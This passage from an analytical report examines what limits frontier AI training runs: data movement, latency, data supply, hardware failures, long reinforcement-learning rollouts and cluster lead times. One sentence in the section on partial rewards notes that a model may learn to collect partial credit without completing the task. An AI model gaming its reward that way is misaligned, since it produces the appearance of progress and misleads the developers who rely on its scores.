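However, the limits depend strongly on batch size and depth. In the simplified formulas, the compute limit grows with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the number of layers. The formulas assume 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens. Meta's 16-million-token batches would raise the limits 16-fold if they were below the critical size. That seems likely, since Zhang and colleagues' fit for a 302-million-parameter model gives a critical size of 36 million tokens when extrapolated to Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens,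 though that is hundreds of times more text than the experiments used.

In the full simulation, the critical batch size grows only as C^(1/6), an exponent that comes from a theoretical argument. Using a DeepSeek formula that grows as C^0.33 raises the data-movement threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The later measurements give about C^0.23 to C^0.26, roughly halfway between the two exponents. The threshold is therefore probably well above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but nobody has measured critical batch sizes anywhere near that scale.

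### What newer chips change

Faster chips do not always make larger runs possible. When memory and network speeds set the limit, the formulas imply that the threshold grows with the fourth power of network speed and the square of memory speed, but falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. A system built from H100s does arithmetic about three times as fast as one built from A100s but moves data only about twice as fast, so the threshold for dense models fell from 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If a new generation doubles all three speeds, the threshold rises fourfold.

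Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested hypothetical versions of the H100 but did not simulate any newer chips. Reducing every latency tenfold raises the threshold to 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting the whole cluster at the speed of NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips in one machine, raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹. Better hardware could therefore raise the threshold by about three orders of magnitude, but only if bandwidth and latency both improve a great deal.

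### Growing demand for text

Developers now train on more text per parameter than the 20 tokens Hoffmann's rule suggests. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used about 39. For a given amount of compute, quadrupling the tokens per parameter doubles the text and halves the size of the model. By the square-root rule, the run then needs 41% more updates, but each token takes half as much computation.

Whether training a smaller model on more text takes longer depends on what limits each update. When chips divide only the batch among themselves, the smaller model is faster. Bergsma and colleagues found that models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter took less time and compute than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter when both used large batches. Near the latency limit, though, time depends mainly on the number of updates and layers, so the extra text becomes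 a disadvantage. Present runs are much closer to the first case.

Sparse models make larger batches easier to use. If a model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, each expert processes on average a thirty-second of the batch, or half a million tokens out of 16 million. As *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains, a larger batch then causes problems mainly in the parts of the model that process every token. But sparsity leaves each chip with smaller matrices. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, the benefits outweigh this drawback on H100s, and the threshold rises from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models to 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones.

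The supply of data is a separate limit. In a 2024 analysis of what could constrain training by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text. After adding images, audio and video, and allowing for quality and some repetition, it estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. These figures are roughly consistent with training on 20 tokens per parameter. At Meta's ratio, the same data would support only half as much compute.

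Running out of text does not by itself lengthen a run. The developer can spend extra compute on a larger model, which needs about the same number of updates because the critical batch size hardly depends on model size. The loss will be higher than with a better balance of model size and data, but the run can still finish on time if the developer can split the extra work across the chips.

Repeating the text adds updates and may also favour smaller batches. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies this with a pool of only 1 billion tokens. Its extrapolations reach about 340 million updates, nearly 300 times as many as Llama's, and 22.6 years of training on 6,144 H100s. No developer would wait that long, so they would use larger batches and accept a higher loss. AI-generated text could also increase the supply. Developers can generate much of it before training begins, which lengthens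 the project but not necessarily the run.

### Hardware failures

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on up to 16,384 chips, with an unplanned interruption about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

The share of time lost to interruptions does not seem to grow in proportion to the number of chips. If it did, and if interruptions caused all the time Meta lost (at most 10% of the run), a 100,000-chip cluster could lose up to 60% of its time, and adding chips beyond about 80,000 would slow training down. But by Epoch's rough estimate, each of the 100,000 chips reported for Grok 3 did at least as much work per day as each of Meta's.

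Developers can lose less time to each failure by saving checkpoints more often, keeping spare machines ready and letting the rest of the cluster continue without the failed part. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave failures out of their simulation, which makes their results somewhat optimistic, but they expect failures to be manageable even with a million chips. Failures are more likely to add days or weeks to a run than to set a firm limit on its size.

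### Several sites instead of a longer run

Limits on electricity may lead developers to train for longer before limits on latency do. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, over 200 times as much power as Llama's cluster. This assumes more efficient chips and a run three times as long as Llama's; without the longer run, it would need about 17 gigawatts. Epoch expected single campuses to supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by then, so a developer could train for longer on one campus or use several at once.

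A developer can train across several sites by putting a complete copy of the model at each one and dividing the batch between them. The sites then need to combine their gradients only once per update. With two sites, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and two bytes per parameter, each site would receive about 0.8 terabytes per update. Spread over six seconds, this transfer would require about 1.1 terabits a second, less than a thousandth of the 4 to 20 petabits a second that Epoch considered feasible between data centres. Signals take about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which hardly matters when an update takes seconds.

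Google probably already trained Gemini Ultra across several sites, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expected a network of sites to have 2 to 45 gigawatts available by 2030, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and considered power a greater obstacle than bandwidth. Using several sites helps with a shortage of power, but it does not reduce the number of updates, and each additional site needs its own share of the batch, so the critical batch size is still a limit.

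### How close present runs are

The table compares these limits with Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph are for three months of training on H100s. The others are Epoch AI's projections for 2030, which allow runs of two to nine months.

| Limit | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power on a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 |
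| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Data movement, dense model | 2 × 10²⁸ | 40 |
| Data movement, sparse model | 7 × 10²⁸ | 140 |
| Supply of text and other data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
| Bandwidth between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ | 600 to 40,000 |
| Latency, three-month run | 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000 |
| Latency, 2030 projection | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

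These limits do not explain why runs take three months today. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach 40 times Grok 4's compute a little over two years after its 2025 release, and 40,000 times after more than six years. At the nearer thresholds, a developer can accept lower utilisation, use larger batches or add sites instead of training for longer. Longer training is still effective, though. Under the simplified formulas, training for nine months instead of three would raise the data-movement threshold for dense models from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

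## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it must finish a rollout, one complete attempt at a task, before a grader can score the attempt. As developers train models on longer tasks, each score takes more compute and arrives later. This led some people to expect AI progress to slow once reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

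In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (April 2026), which offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave two reasons to expect AI progress to slow. A model may have to do many days' worth of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each unit of compute yields less reward signal. Developers had also raised reinforcement learning compute by many orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and could not quickly do so again. Yet progress had stayed fast and might even have sped up, so Patel asked what the argument had missed.

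The argument is that long tasks increase both the compute and the time needed for training. More chips can supply the compute, but they reduce the time much less, because a model writes a rollout one token at a time. A developer with plenty of compute could still wait months for scores.

### Information per token

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how much compute reinforcement learning needs in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A language model picks each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so learning which one came next gives it at most about 16 bits of information. Much of any text is predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn for most of pre-training.

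A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, however long the rollout was. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score is worth

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per rollout at a 50% success rate, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A developer who wants a highly reliable model therefore gets less information from each rollout as its success rate rises above 50%.

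DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 12,000 tokens on each competition maths problem, and a later version used 23,000. At those lengths, reinforcement learning yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote around a million tokens for each software task that takes people about an hour and a half. Reinforcement learning on such tasks then provides about a millionth as much information per token as pre-training.

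Ord lists several reasons why this may matter less than it seems. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from ordinary text. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is also more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A grader can award partial credit, although Ord doubts that this would give a model more than a few useful bits.

The ratio also doesn't show how much compute training needs, because that depends on how many scores the model needs to learn from. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 1,000 updates, each based on 1,000 rollouts of a million tokens. At two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the training needs 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Long contexts and low utilisation during generation could make the cost ten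 or more times higher than this FLOP count implies, but it would still be affordable.

Spending estimates from 2025 also suggest that long rollouts were cheap. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a long rollout cost 10 cents to a dollar and that developers might run 100 to 1,000 of them on each hard software task. It is much less certain that a million pass-or-fail scores can teach a model everything it needs for long tasks.

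### The 10,000-fold rule

Ord's other estimate uses performance data. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning and the other the effect of more compute while answering. Each covered roughly a 100-fold increase. With 100 times the compute for answering, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, but with 100 times the reinforcement learning it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. (Taken literally, the figures give about 4,000, but Ord treats the second slope as exactly half the first.)

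Reinforcement learning was still worth scaling up at first because developers had used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. If the two take equal compute, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

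Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies that the evidence for the rule is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and the slopes depend on a few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study that Epoch cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as the widely used algorithm GRPO did. Doubling the slope halves the orders of magnitude of compute needed for the same gain, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. However, the study used far less compute than o1 or o3.

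Epoch also disputes Ord's conclusion that using these models will remain expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at around a third of the cost. Epoch cautions that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so costs may be falling more slowly than it estimates.

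This evidence is about the cost of using a model, so it only partly answers Patel. But a model that needs fewer tokens to solve a problem also has shorter training rollouts on such problems, so the cost of training on a given task can fall even while the hardest tasks in the training set get longer.

Published scaling curves for reinforcement learning show why the slope matters so much. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted their results more reliably than the power laws used for pre-training:

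R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of tasks the model passes after compute C, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the score it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is about 10,000 times for B = 0.3 and 100 times for B = 0.6.

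*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the work behind this curve used over 400,000 chip-hours. With a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Better pre-training can therefore greatly reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau of the S-curve appears only late in training, beyond the compute most researchers have. Before that, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits about as well. Both formulas fitted past results almost perfectly. Their predictions for maths were reliable up to twice the compute, but those for coding and planning varied more. Predictions that hold at twice the compute may not hold at 10,000 times, so the public data can neither confirm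 nor rule out Ord's figure. The curves also come from fixed sets of tasks, so they don't measure how much more compute longer tasks need.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

At 100 tokens a second, a million-token rollout takes 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If each update must wait for rollouts from the latest version of the model, 1,000 updates take 116 days, even if grading and training take no time.

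| Tokens in the longest rollout | Tokens per second | Time per rollout | Time for 1,000 updates in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.7 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 10 million | 100 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

The longest rollout in each batch determines how long the batch takes, and it can be far longer than the typical one. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that the longest responses were 25 to 32 times the median length. If the median is a million tokens, a response 25 times as long takes nearly three days. Most of the chips are idle while the last few responses finish, and *Seer* (2025) finds that this wait can take up almost half of the generation time.

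Developers can't simply drop the slow responses. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, argues that the longest responses contain the most valuable reasoning. Discarding them would also bias the model towards short answers. Adding chips doesn't solve the problem either, because generation speed depends mostly on how fast a chip can read the model's parameters from memory. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, likewise finds that extra chips shorten the training calculations but only marginally reduce the wait for long responses.

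A task that takes a person a long time doesn't necessarily require an equally long rollout. METR (2026) stresses that its time horizons measure human labour, not how long an AI system works on its own. If a model does a day's work in an hour, a training rollout on that task takes an hour. A model can also be slower than a person. If Ord's guess that o3 uses a million tokens on a 90-minute task is right, o3 would take longer than 90 minutes at 100 tokens a second.

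### Keeping the chips busy

Developers can run thousands of rollouts at once, which makes each update more accurate. On long tasks, it is harder to tell from scores which actions helped, so each update needs more rollouts. Developers can solve much of this problem by using more compute to run the extra rollouts in parallel. But as in pre-training, larger batches can reduce the number of updates only so far, and developers must still wait for each rollout to finish.

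Asynchronous training addresses the wait for slow rollouts by updating the model on completed ones while the others continue. By the time a long rollout ends, the model has changed, so it is trained on the behaviour of an older version. If the versions differ too much, the old rollout becomes a poor guide to what the current model should do differently.

Some systems pause unfinished rollouts at each update and resume them with the new parameters. The model must then reprocess everything it has written, which is slow for long responses, and the finished rollout mixes the behaviour of several versions. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping several versions of the model running at once, so that each rollout finishes under the version that started it. They also limit how old, in updates, a rollout can be when it is used for training. The table shows their speed-ups over synchronous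 training.

| Test of DORA | Faster rollout stage | Faster overall |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model, 64 chips | 8.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 32-billion-parameter model, 128 chips | 5.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Production use, including a model of about 500 billion parameters | 3.6 to 6.2 times | 2 to 4 times |

On 64 chips, the time the system spent only waiting for rollouts fell from 14.9 minutes per update to 1.8, because it did other work while they ran. The overall gains are smaller because the training calculations still take time. AReaL, another asynchronous system, sped up training by as much as 2.77 times, according to *Relax* (2026).

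Asynchronous training can make learning less stable. In the DORA tests, the model learned somewhat more slowly under a setting that allowed older rollouts than under a stricter one. *APRIL* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between stability and full use of the hardware, and *Seer* notes that many developers still prefer synchronous training. They can reduce the wait in other ways, such as speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. This speeds up generation without using old rollouts. RollPacker cut rollout time by up to 22% by adjusting how it divides the model among chips as the workload changes.

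The tolerance for old rollouts sets a limit on what asynchrony can do. Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk by the heads of the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning, say that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. If a rollout may be at most K updates old when it finishes, then

training duration ≥ number of updates × rollout time / K

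With a lag of eight, the training in the 116-day example would take 14.5 days. A 90-day phase with 1,000 updates could use rollouts of up to about 17 hours, or 6 million tokens at 100 tokens a second. With week-long rollouts, the same number of updates would take 2.4 years. Eight is one company's rule of thumb, and a better correction for old data could allow a longer lag. But the published tests used much shorter rollouts. DORA's production responses had at most 64,000 tokens, which would take about 11 minutes to generate at the same speed.

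Hardware failures also do more damage when rollouts are long, because each one can waste many hours of unfinished work. *Laminar* (2025) describes a system that separates the machines running rollouts from each other and from training, so the rest can continue when one of them fails.

### Learning before the task ends

Partial rewards can reduce both the compute and the time that training needs. A grader might award credit for each test a program passes, or for each completed stage of a project. If completing the stages predicts final success well, the model gets several useful scores from one rollout and can learn from the early ones before the rollout ends. Otherwise, it may learn to collect partial credit without completing the task.

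A developer can also train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how likely an unfinished attempt is to succeed. The main model then learns from changes in the estimate, without waiting for the real outcome. Taylor and Taylor recommend critics for tasks that take weeks, because old rollouts would otherwise exceed the acceptable lag and leave the chips idle. However, any systematic error in the critic's estimates carries over into what the main model learns, and training two models together is more complicated.

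Transfer from short tasks may help even more. If a model has already learned to write functions, find bugs and check its work, it needs long rollouts mainly to learn how to combine those skills. Developers can start with short tasks and gradually lengthen them, an approach called curriculum learning. Pre-training also helps because it exposes the model to plans, reports and code from projects that took people months.

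Ord is more pessimistic about transfer. He suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep ability in the areas developers train on but little improvement elsewhere, and gives DeepMind's Atari systems as an example. These systems became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. But they had no broad pre-training, so they may be a poor guide to modern language models.

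### Tasks that wait on the world

Some tasks are slow for reasons unrelated to the model. A laboratory experiment may take two weeks because cells need that long to grow. With strictly sequential updates, learning from 1,000 rounds of such experiments would take 38 years. Allowing a lag of eight updates reduces this to 4.8 years, and also cutting the number of updates to 100 reduces it to about six months.

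Faster generation saves almost no time in this case. Parallel rollouts still help, but each one needs its own samples, equipment and staff. Running 1,000 experiments per update would require a large automated laboratory, and 100 updates would use 100,000 experiments. Critics can provide scores before the experiments finish, but developers can't check how accurate those scores are on a new kind of experiment until some of the results arrive.

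Historical records or simulations can sometimes replace waiting for real outcomes. In General Reasoning's KellyBench, AI agents build models for betting on an English Premier League season and work through a year of past matches in a simulation. All of the frontier models General Reasoning tested lost money on average. Replaying the past works for betting because an agent's bet wouldn't have changed who won. It doesn't work for an experiment nobody has done, or for a business decision that would have changed how customers and competitors behaved.

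Transfer is therefore the most important way to reduce the delay in training models for physical and commercial work. A model that can learn good experimental judgement from published papers, simulations and quick experiments may need only a few slow experiments. Faster chips won't remove the delay if the model can't learn this way.

### Why progress did not slow

Sean Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* offers three possible explanations. The first is that developers may be getting far more out of the same chips. Training code contains mistakes that waste compute, and Goedecke cites a report that GPT-4's initial training run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the job. Fixing errors like this could save more than the extra compute that longer tasks require.

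Bug fixes probably do not explain much of the missing slowdown. Discussing a similar claim in 2025, Greenblatt argued that companies make new mistakes each time they move to a larger scale. He found it hard to imagine that avoiding these mistakes would yield more than a factor of four, which he estimated to be equivalent to about half a year of progress. Better algorithms are a stronger version of the same explanation, since Epoch's reply suggests they can change the slope of the curve.

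Goedecke also suggests that progress may have slowed without anyone noticing. People easily spot the mistakes of a model less capable than they are, but struggle to judge one that is about as capable or more so. This is a fair reason to be wary of impressions, but it doesn't explain results on tasks with objective scores, such as the roughly sixfold rise in time horizons that METR reports for the nine months to January 2026.

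The third explanation is that models improved through traits other than intelligence. In a well-known test, models failed to solve long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Goedecke says the models worked out that the solution would take hundreds of steps and did not attempt it, although they could easily have written a program to solve the puzzle. He speculates that training on longer tasks taught models to keep going. Persistence could help with almost any task, and a model might learn it from relatively few long rollouts. Goedecke calls this a pet theory, but it would explain how a small amount of information could produce a large gain.

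Another answer, suggested by Patel's second reason for expecting a slowdown, is that a one-time increase in reinforcement learning hid the growing cost of each score. A contributor to *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* assumes that reinforcement learning moved the trend forward by about a year, and expects scaling to slow later as data centres become too expensive. The explanation fits the period from o1 to Grok 4 well, because developers could increase reinforcement learning enormously while adding little to the total cost of training. In October 2025, Ord thought that leading companies other than xAI could still increase it another tenfold cheaply. That could explain fast progress into early 2026, but the explanation becomes less convincing the longer fast progress continues after the cheap increases run out.

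Greenblatt gives a more general reason not to expect a visible slowdown. Steady trends in AI come from many separate advances, each of which seems exceptional to the people working on it, and without them progress would have slowed. Better training tasks were one of these advances. On this view, longer rollouts were a real obstacle, but developers overcame it at about the usual rate. This would explain the smooth trend, but the same explanation could be given for almost any obstacle that didn't slow progress.

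The argument was probably right that long rollouts are a problem, but wrong about how soon they would become one. Rollouts of minutes or a few hours are practical, and asynchronous training can keep hardware busy during most of the wait. The difficulty grows sharply when rollouts last longer than about a day, and there is no public evidence that frontier developers have trained on large numbers of rollouts that long.

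### Testing the horizon-length hypothesis

The horizon-length hypothesis says that the compute needed to learn a task rises with the time the model waits for feedback, as in the multiplier H in Cotra's forecast. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by an Epoch researcher, tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use it in practice, because they don't know how to measure a task's horizon and can't easily account for methods such as curriculum learning. Someone learning to run a company, for instance, may wait years for some lessons but see a customer reject an offer the day it is made.

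An experiment could test the hypothesis by counting how many complete rollouts a model needs:

compute ∝ number of rollouts × tokens per rollout

Suppose researchers make tasks ten times longer. If the model needs the same number of rollouts to reach a 50% success rate, the compute rises tenfold, as the hypothesis predicts. If earlier training on short tasks cuts the number of rollouts to a tenth, the compute stays the same. To test this, researchers would train copies of one model on the same kind of task at several lengths, and plot the compute against length on logarithmic scales. A slope near one would support the hypothesis, and a slope near zero would count strongly against it. They would also have to include the compute spent on short practice tasks, or they would underestimate the total.

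Longer tasks may simply be harder, so the researchers would need a second comparison. They could keep the tasks identical and change only when the model gets its scores, either after each stage or all at the end. If the model needs much more training when the scores come at the end, the delay itself slows learning.

Outside researchers could look for the same effect in released models by comparing tasks that take people equally long but give feedback at different speeds. A month of programming with automatic tests gives feedback within minutes, while a month of laboratory work may not. If models improve equally fast at both without large numbers of slow training rollouts, forecasters can stop treating horizon length as a major obstacle to progress. If models' performance on laboratory work and business decisions falls steadily further behind, the hypothesis becomes more credible. The KellyBench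 losses are only weak evidence for it, because Taylor and Taylor also blame a shortage of open-ended training tasks.

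## From planning a cluster to releasing a model

Since 2023, a frontier training run has taken about three months, but the whole project can last for years. Before training, a developer must plan a cluster, pay for it and wait for it to be built. After training, the developer must improve, test and release the model. Getting a cluster now takes much longer than it used to, because the largest ones need their own buildings and power supplies. The wait between training and release has probably become shorter, and developers now release new models every few months.

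### Why bigger clusters take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of AI companies' compute. Lead time is the time from planning a project to deploying the model it produces. Investors do not know how much a far larger system would earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. But each stage takes longer than the last, so evidence of returns arrives later and growth slows.

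| What the developer waits for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
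| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies can supply up to a few thousand chips within days, enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that wants tens of thousands usually buys them. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new data centre. A million can need over a gigawatt of power, and large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Beyond that, the chip industry has to grow. Equipment for an existing factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits.

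Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the midpoints of the ranges in the table gives almost exactly that. However, the slope falls to about nine months per tenfold increase if we leave out the new chip factory, which is an unusual case. A chipmaker builds a factory for many customers and can start before any one of them needs it, so an AI company may not have to wait the full four or five years.

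The rule applies to a company's total compute, not to its largest training run. Edelman and Ho thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

When Edelman and Ho were writing, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, reaching a trillion dollars' worth, 67 times as much, would take 5.3 years. Edelman and Ho put this at around 2030 and estimate that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

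This "cluster" is best understood as all the computing hardware OpenAI would have across its sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading single system in 2030 will cost $200 billion, contain 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power.

One extra year for each tenfold increase gives a delay of 1.8 years, not five. To explain the rest, Edelman and Ho say only that the delays "accumulate", and they give no formula. One assumption that reproduces their date is that every year's growth has to wait for the extra lead time. If compute has already risen by x tenfold steps, growth that used to take one year then takes 1 + x years. At 2.2-fold a year, x rises by 0.342 for each year of normal growth, so over n such years

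total delay = 0.342 × n² / 2

With n = 5.3, the delay is just under five years. The table also shows the delay under two milder assumptions and for smaller increases in lead time.

| How the delays combine | 12 months per tenfold | 8 months per tenfold | 4 months per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delay for the whole expansion | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Two stages, the second starting after the first | 2.8 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
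| Every year's growth delayed | 4.9 years | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |

The five-year delay therefore seems to depend on the strong assumption that a company cannot order next year's chips until this year's are running. In Edelman and Ho's own example, investors expand in tenfold stages, which is closer to the middle row.

Edelman and Ho also doubt the size of the effect. Near the end of the article, they say that lead times might increase by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, although they earlier gave the figure as about a year. They don't explain the difference. Lead times could also shrink. xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. With better benchmarks, investors might be able to see how useful a model is before anyone deploys it. Edelman and Ho still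 expect a slowdown, but they are confident only about the direction of the effect.

### What happened to compute in 2026

OpenAI's spending on compute has sped up. If every year's growth had to wait for the extra lead time, the growth of its compute would instead have slowed from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold a year by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, at about fourfold a year. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

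Across the industry, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Most of that slowdown came before Edelman and Ho made their forecast. It followed a surge in orders after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so longer lead times did not necessarily cause it. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Any further slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because NVIDIA had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July.

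The 2.5-fold figure is for new chips, while Epoch AI has separately estimated that the total stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. The stock grew faster partly because it started small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold each year. The two companies together had only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still expand by taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to others.

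This can continue for only a few years. Suppose the two companies start with a 20% share and increase their compute fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, chip factories and power supplies would largely limit their growth, and the longest waits in Edelman and Ho's table would apply to them directly. OpenAI's plans suggest slightly slower growth. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

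The forecast of a slowdown has therefore not come true so far, but it has had only about a year to do so. Many data centres that opened in 2026 began as projects in 2024 or 2025, and the effects of longer projects may not be visible until 2027 or later.

### How long the largest sites take to build

Individual sites seem to take longer to build as they get bigger. xAI built Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in four months. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list its second site, Colossus 2, with no capacity on 28 February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 1.1 million by July 2026, 16 months after the first entry. That is about a year longer than Colossus took, for 11 times the computing power, which matches Edelman and Ho's rule almost exactly. But this compares only two sites from one company, and the first entry may not mark the start of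 construction.

Another way to check for delays is to compare earlier plans with later progress. The table does this for five sites, using Epoch AI's 2025 listings and its June 2026 data, with chip counts in H100 equivalents. Dates from June 2026 onwards are projections.

| Site | Listed in 2025 | Data from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 2 | 1.4 million in 2026 | 1.1 million in July 2026 |
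| Microsoft, Atlanta | 680,000 in 2026 | 740,000 in June 2026 |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | 760,000 in 2026 | 510,000 in May 2026, 1.0 million in November 2026 |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | 1.8 million in 2026 | 450,000 in April 2026, 890,000 in February 2027 |
| Meta, Hyperion in Louisiana | 5.1 million in 2030 | 3.7 million in January 2028 |

Atlanta and Abilene are on schedule or ahead of it. Colossus 2 is somewhat smaller than planned, and Wisconsin is far behind. Hyperion should reach about three-quarters of its listed size two years early, although the 2025 figure was a very rough estimate based on its power supply. Edelman and Ho had cited Hyperion as a project with a lead time of four to five years. There is no clear sign from these sites that the largest projects are slipping further behind their plans.

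Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site should then reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and Hyperion should reach 3.7 million three months later. If so, the record will have grown 37-fold in the 40 months since Colossus opened, or about threefold a year, slightly below the earlier trend. If sites of this size take two or three years to build and several companies started at about the same time, one would expect a lull of over a year followed by several huge openings.

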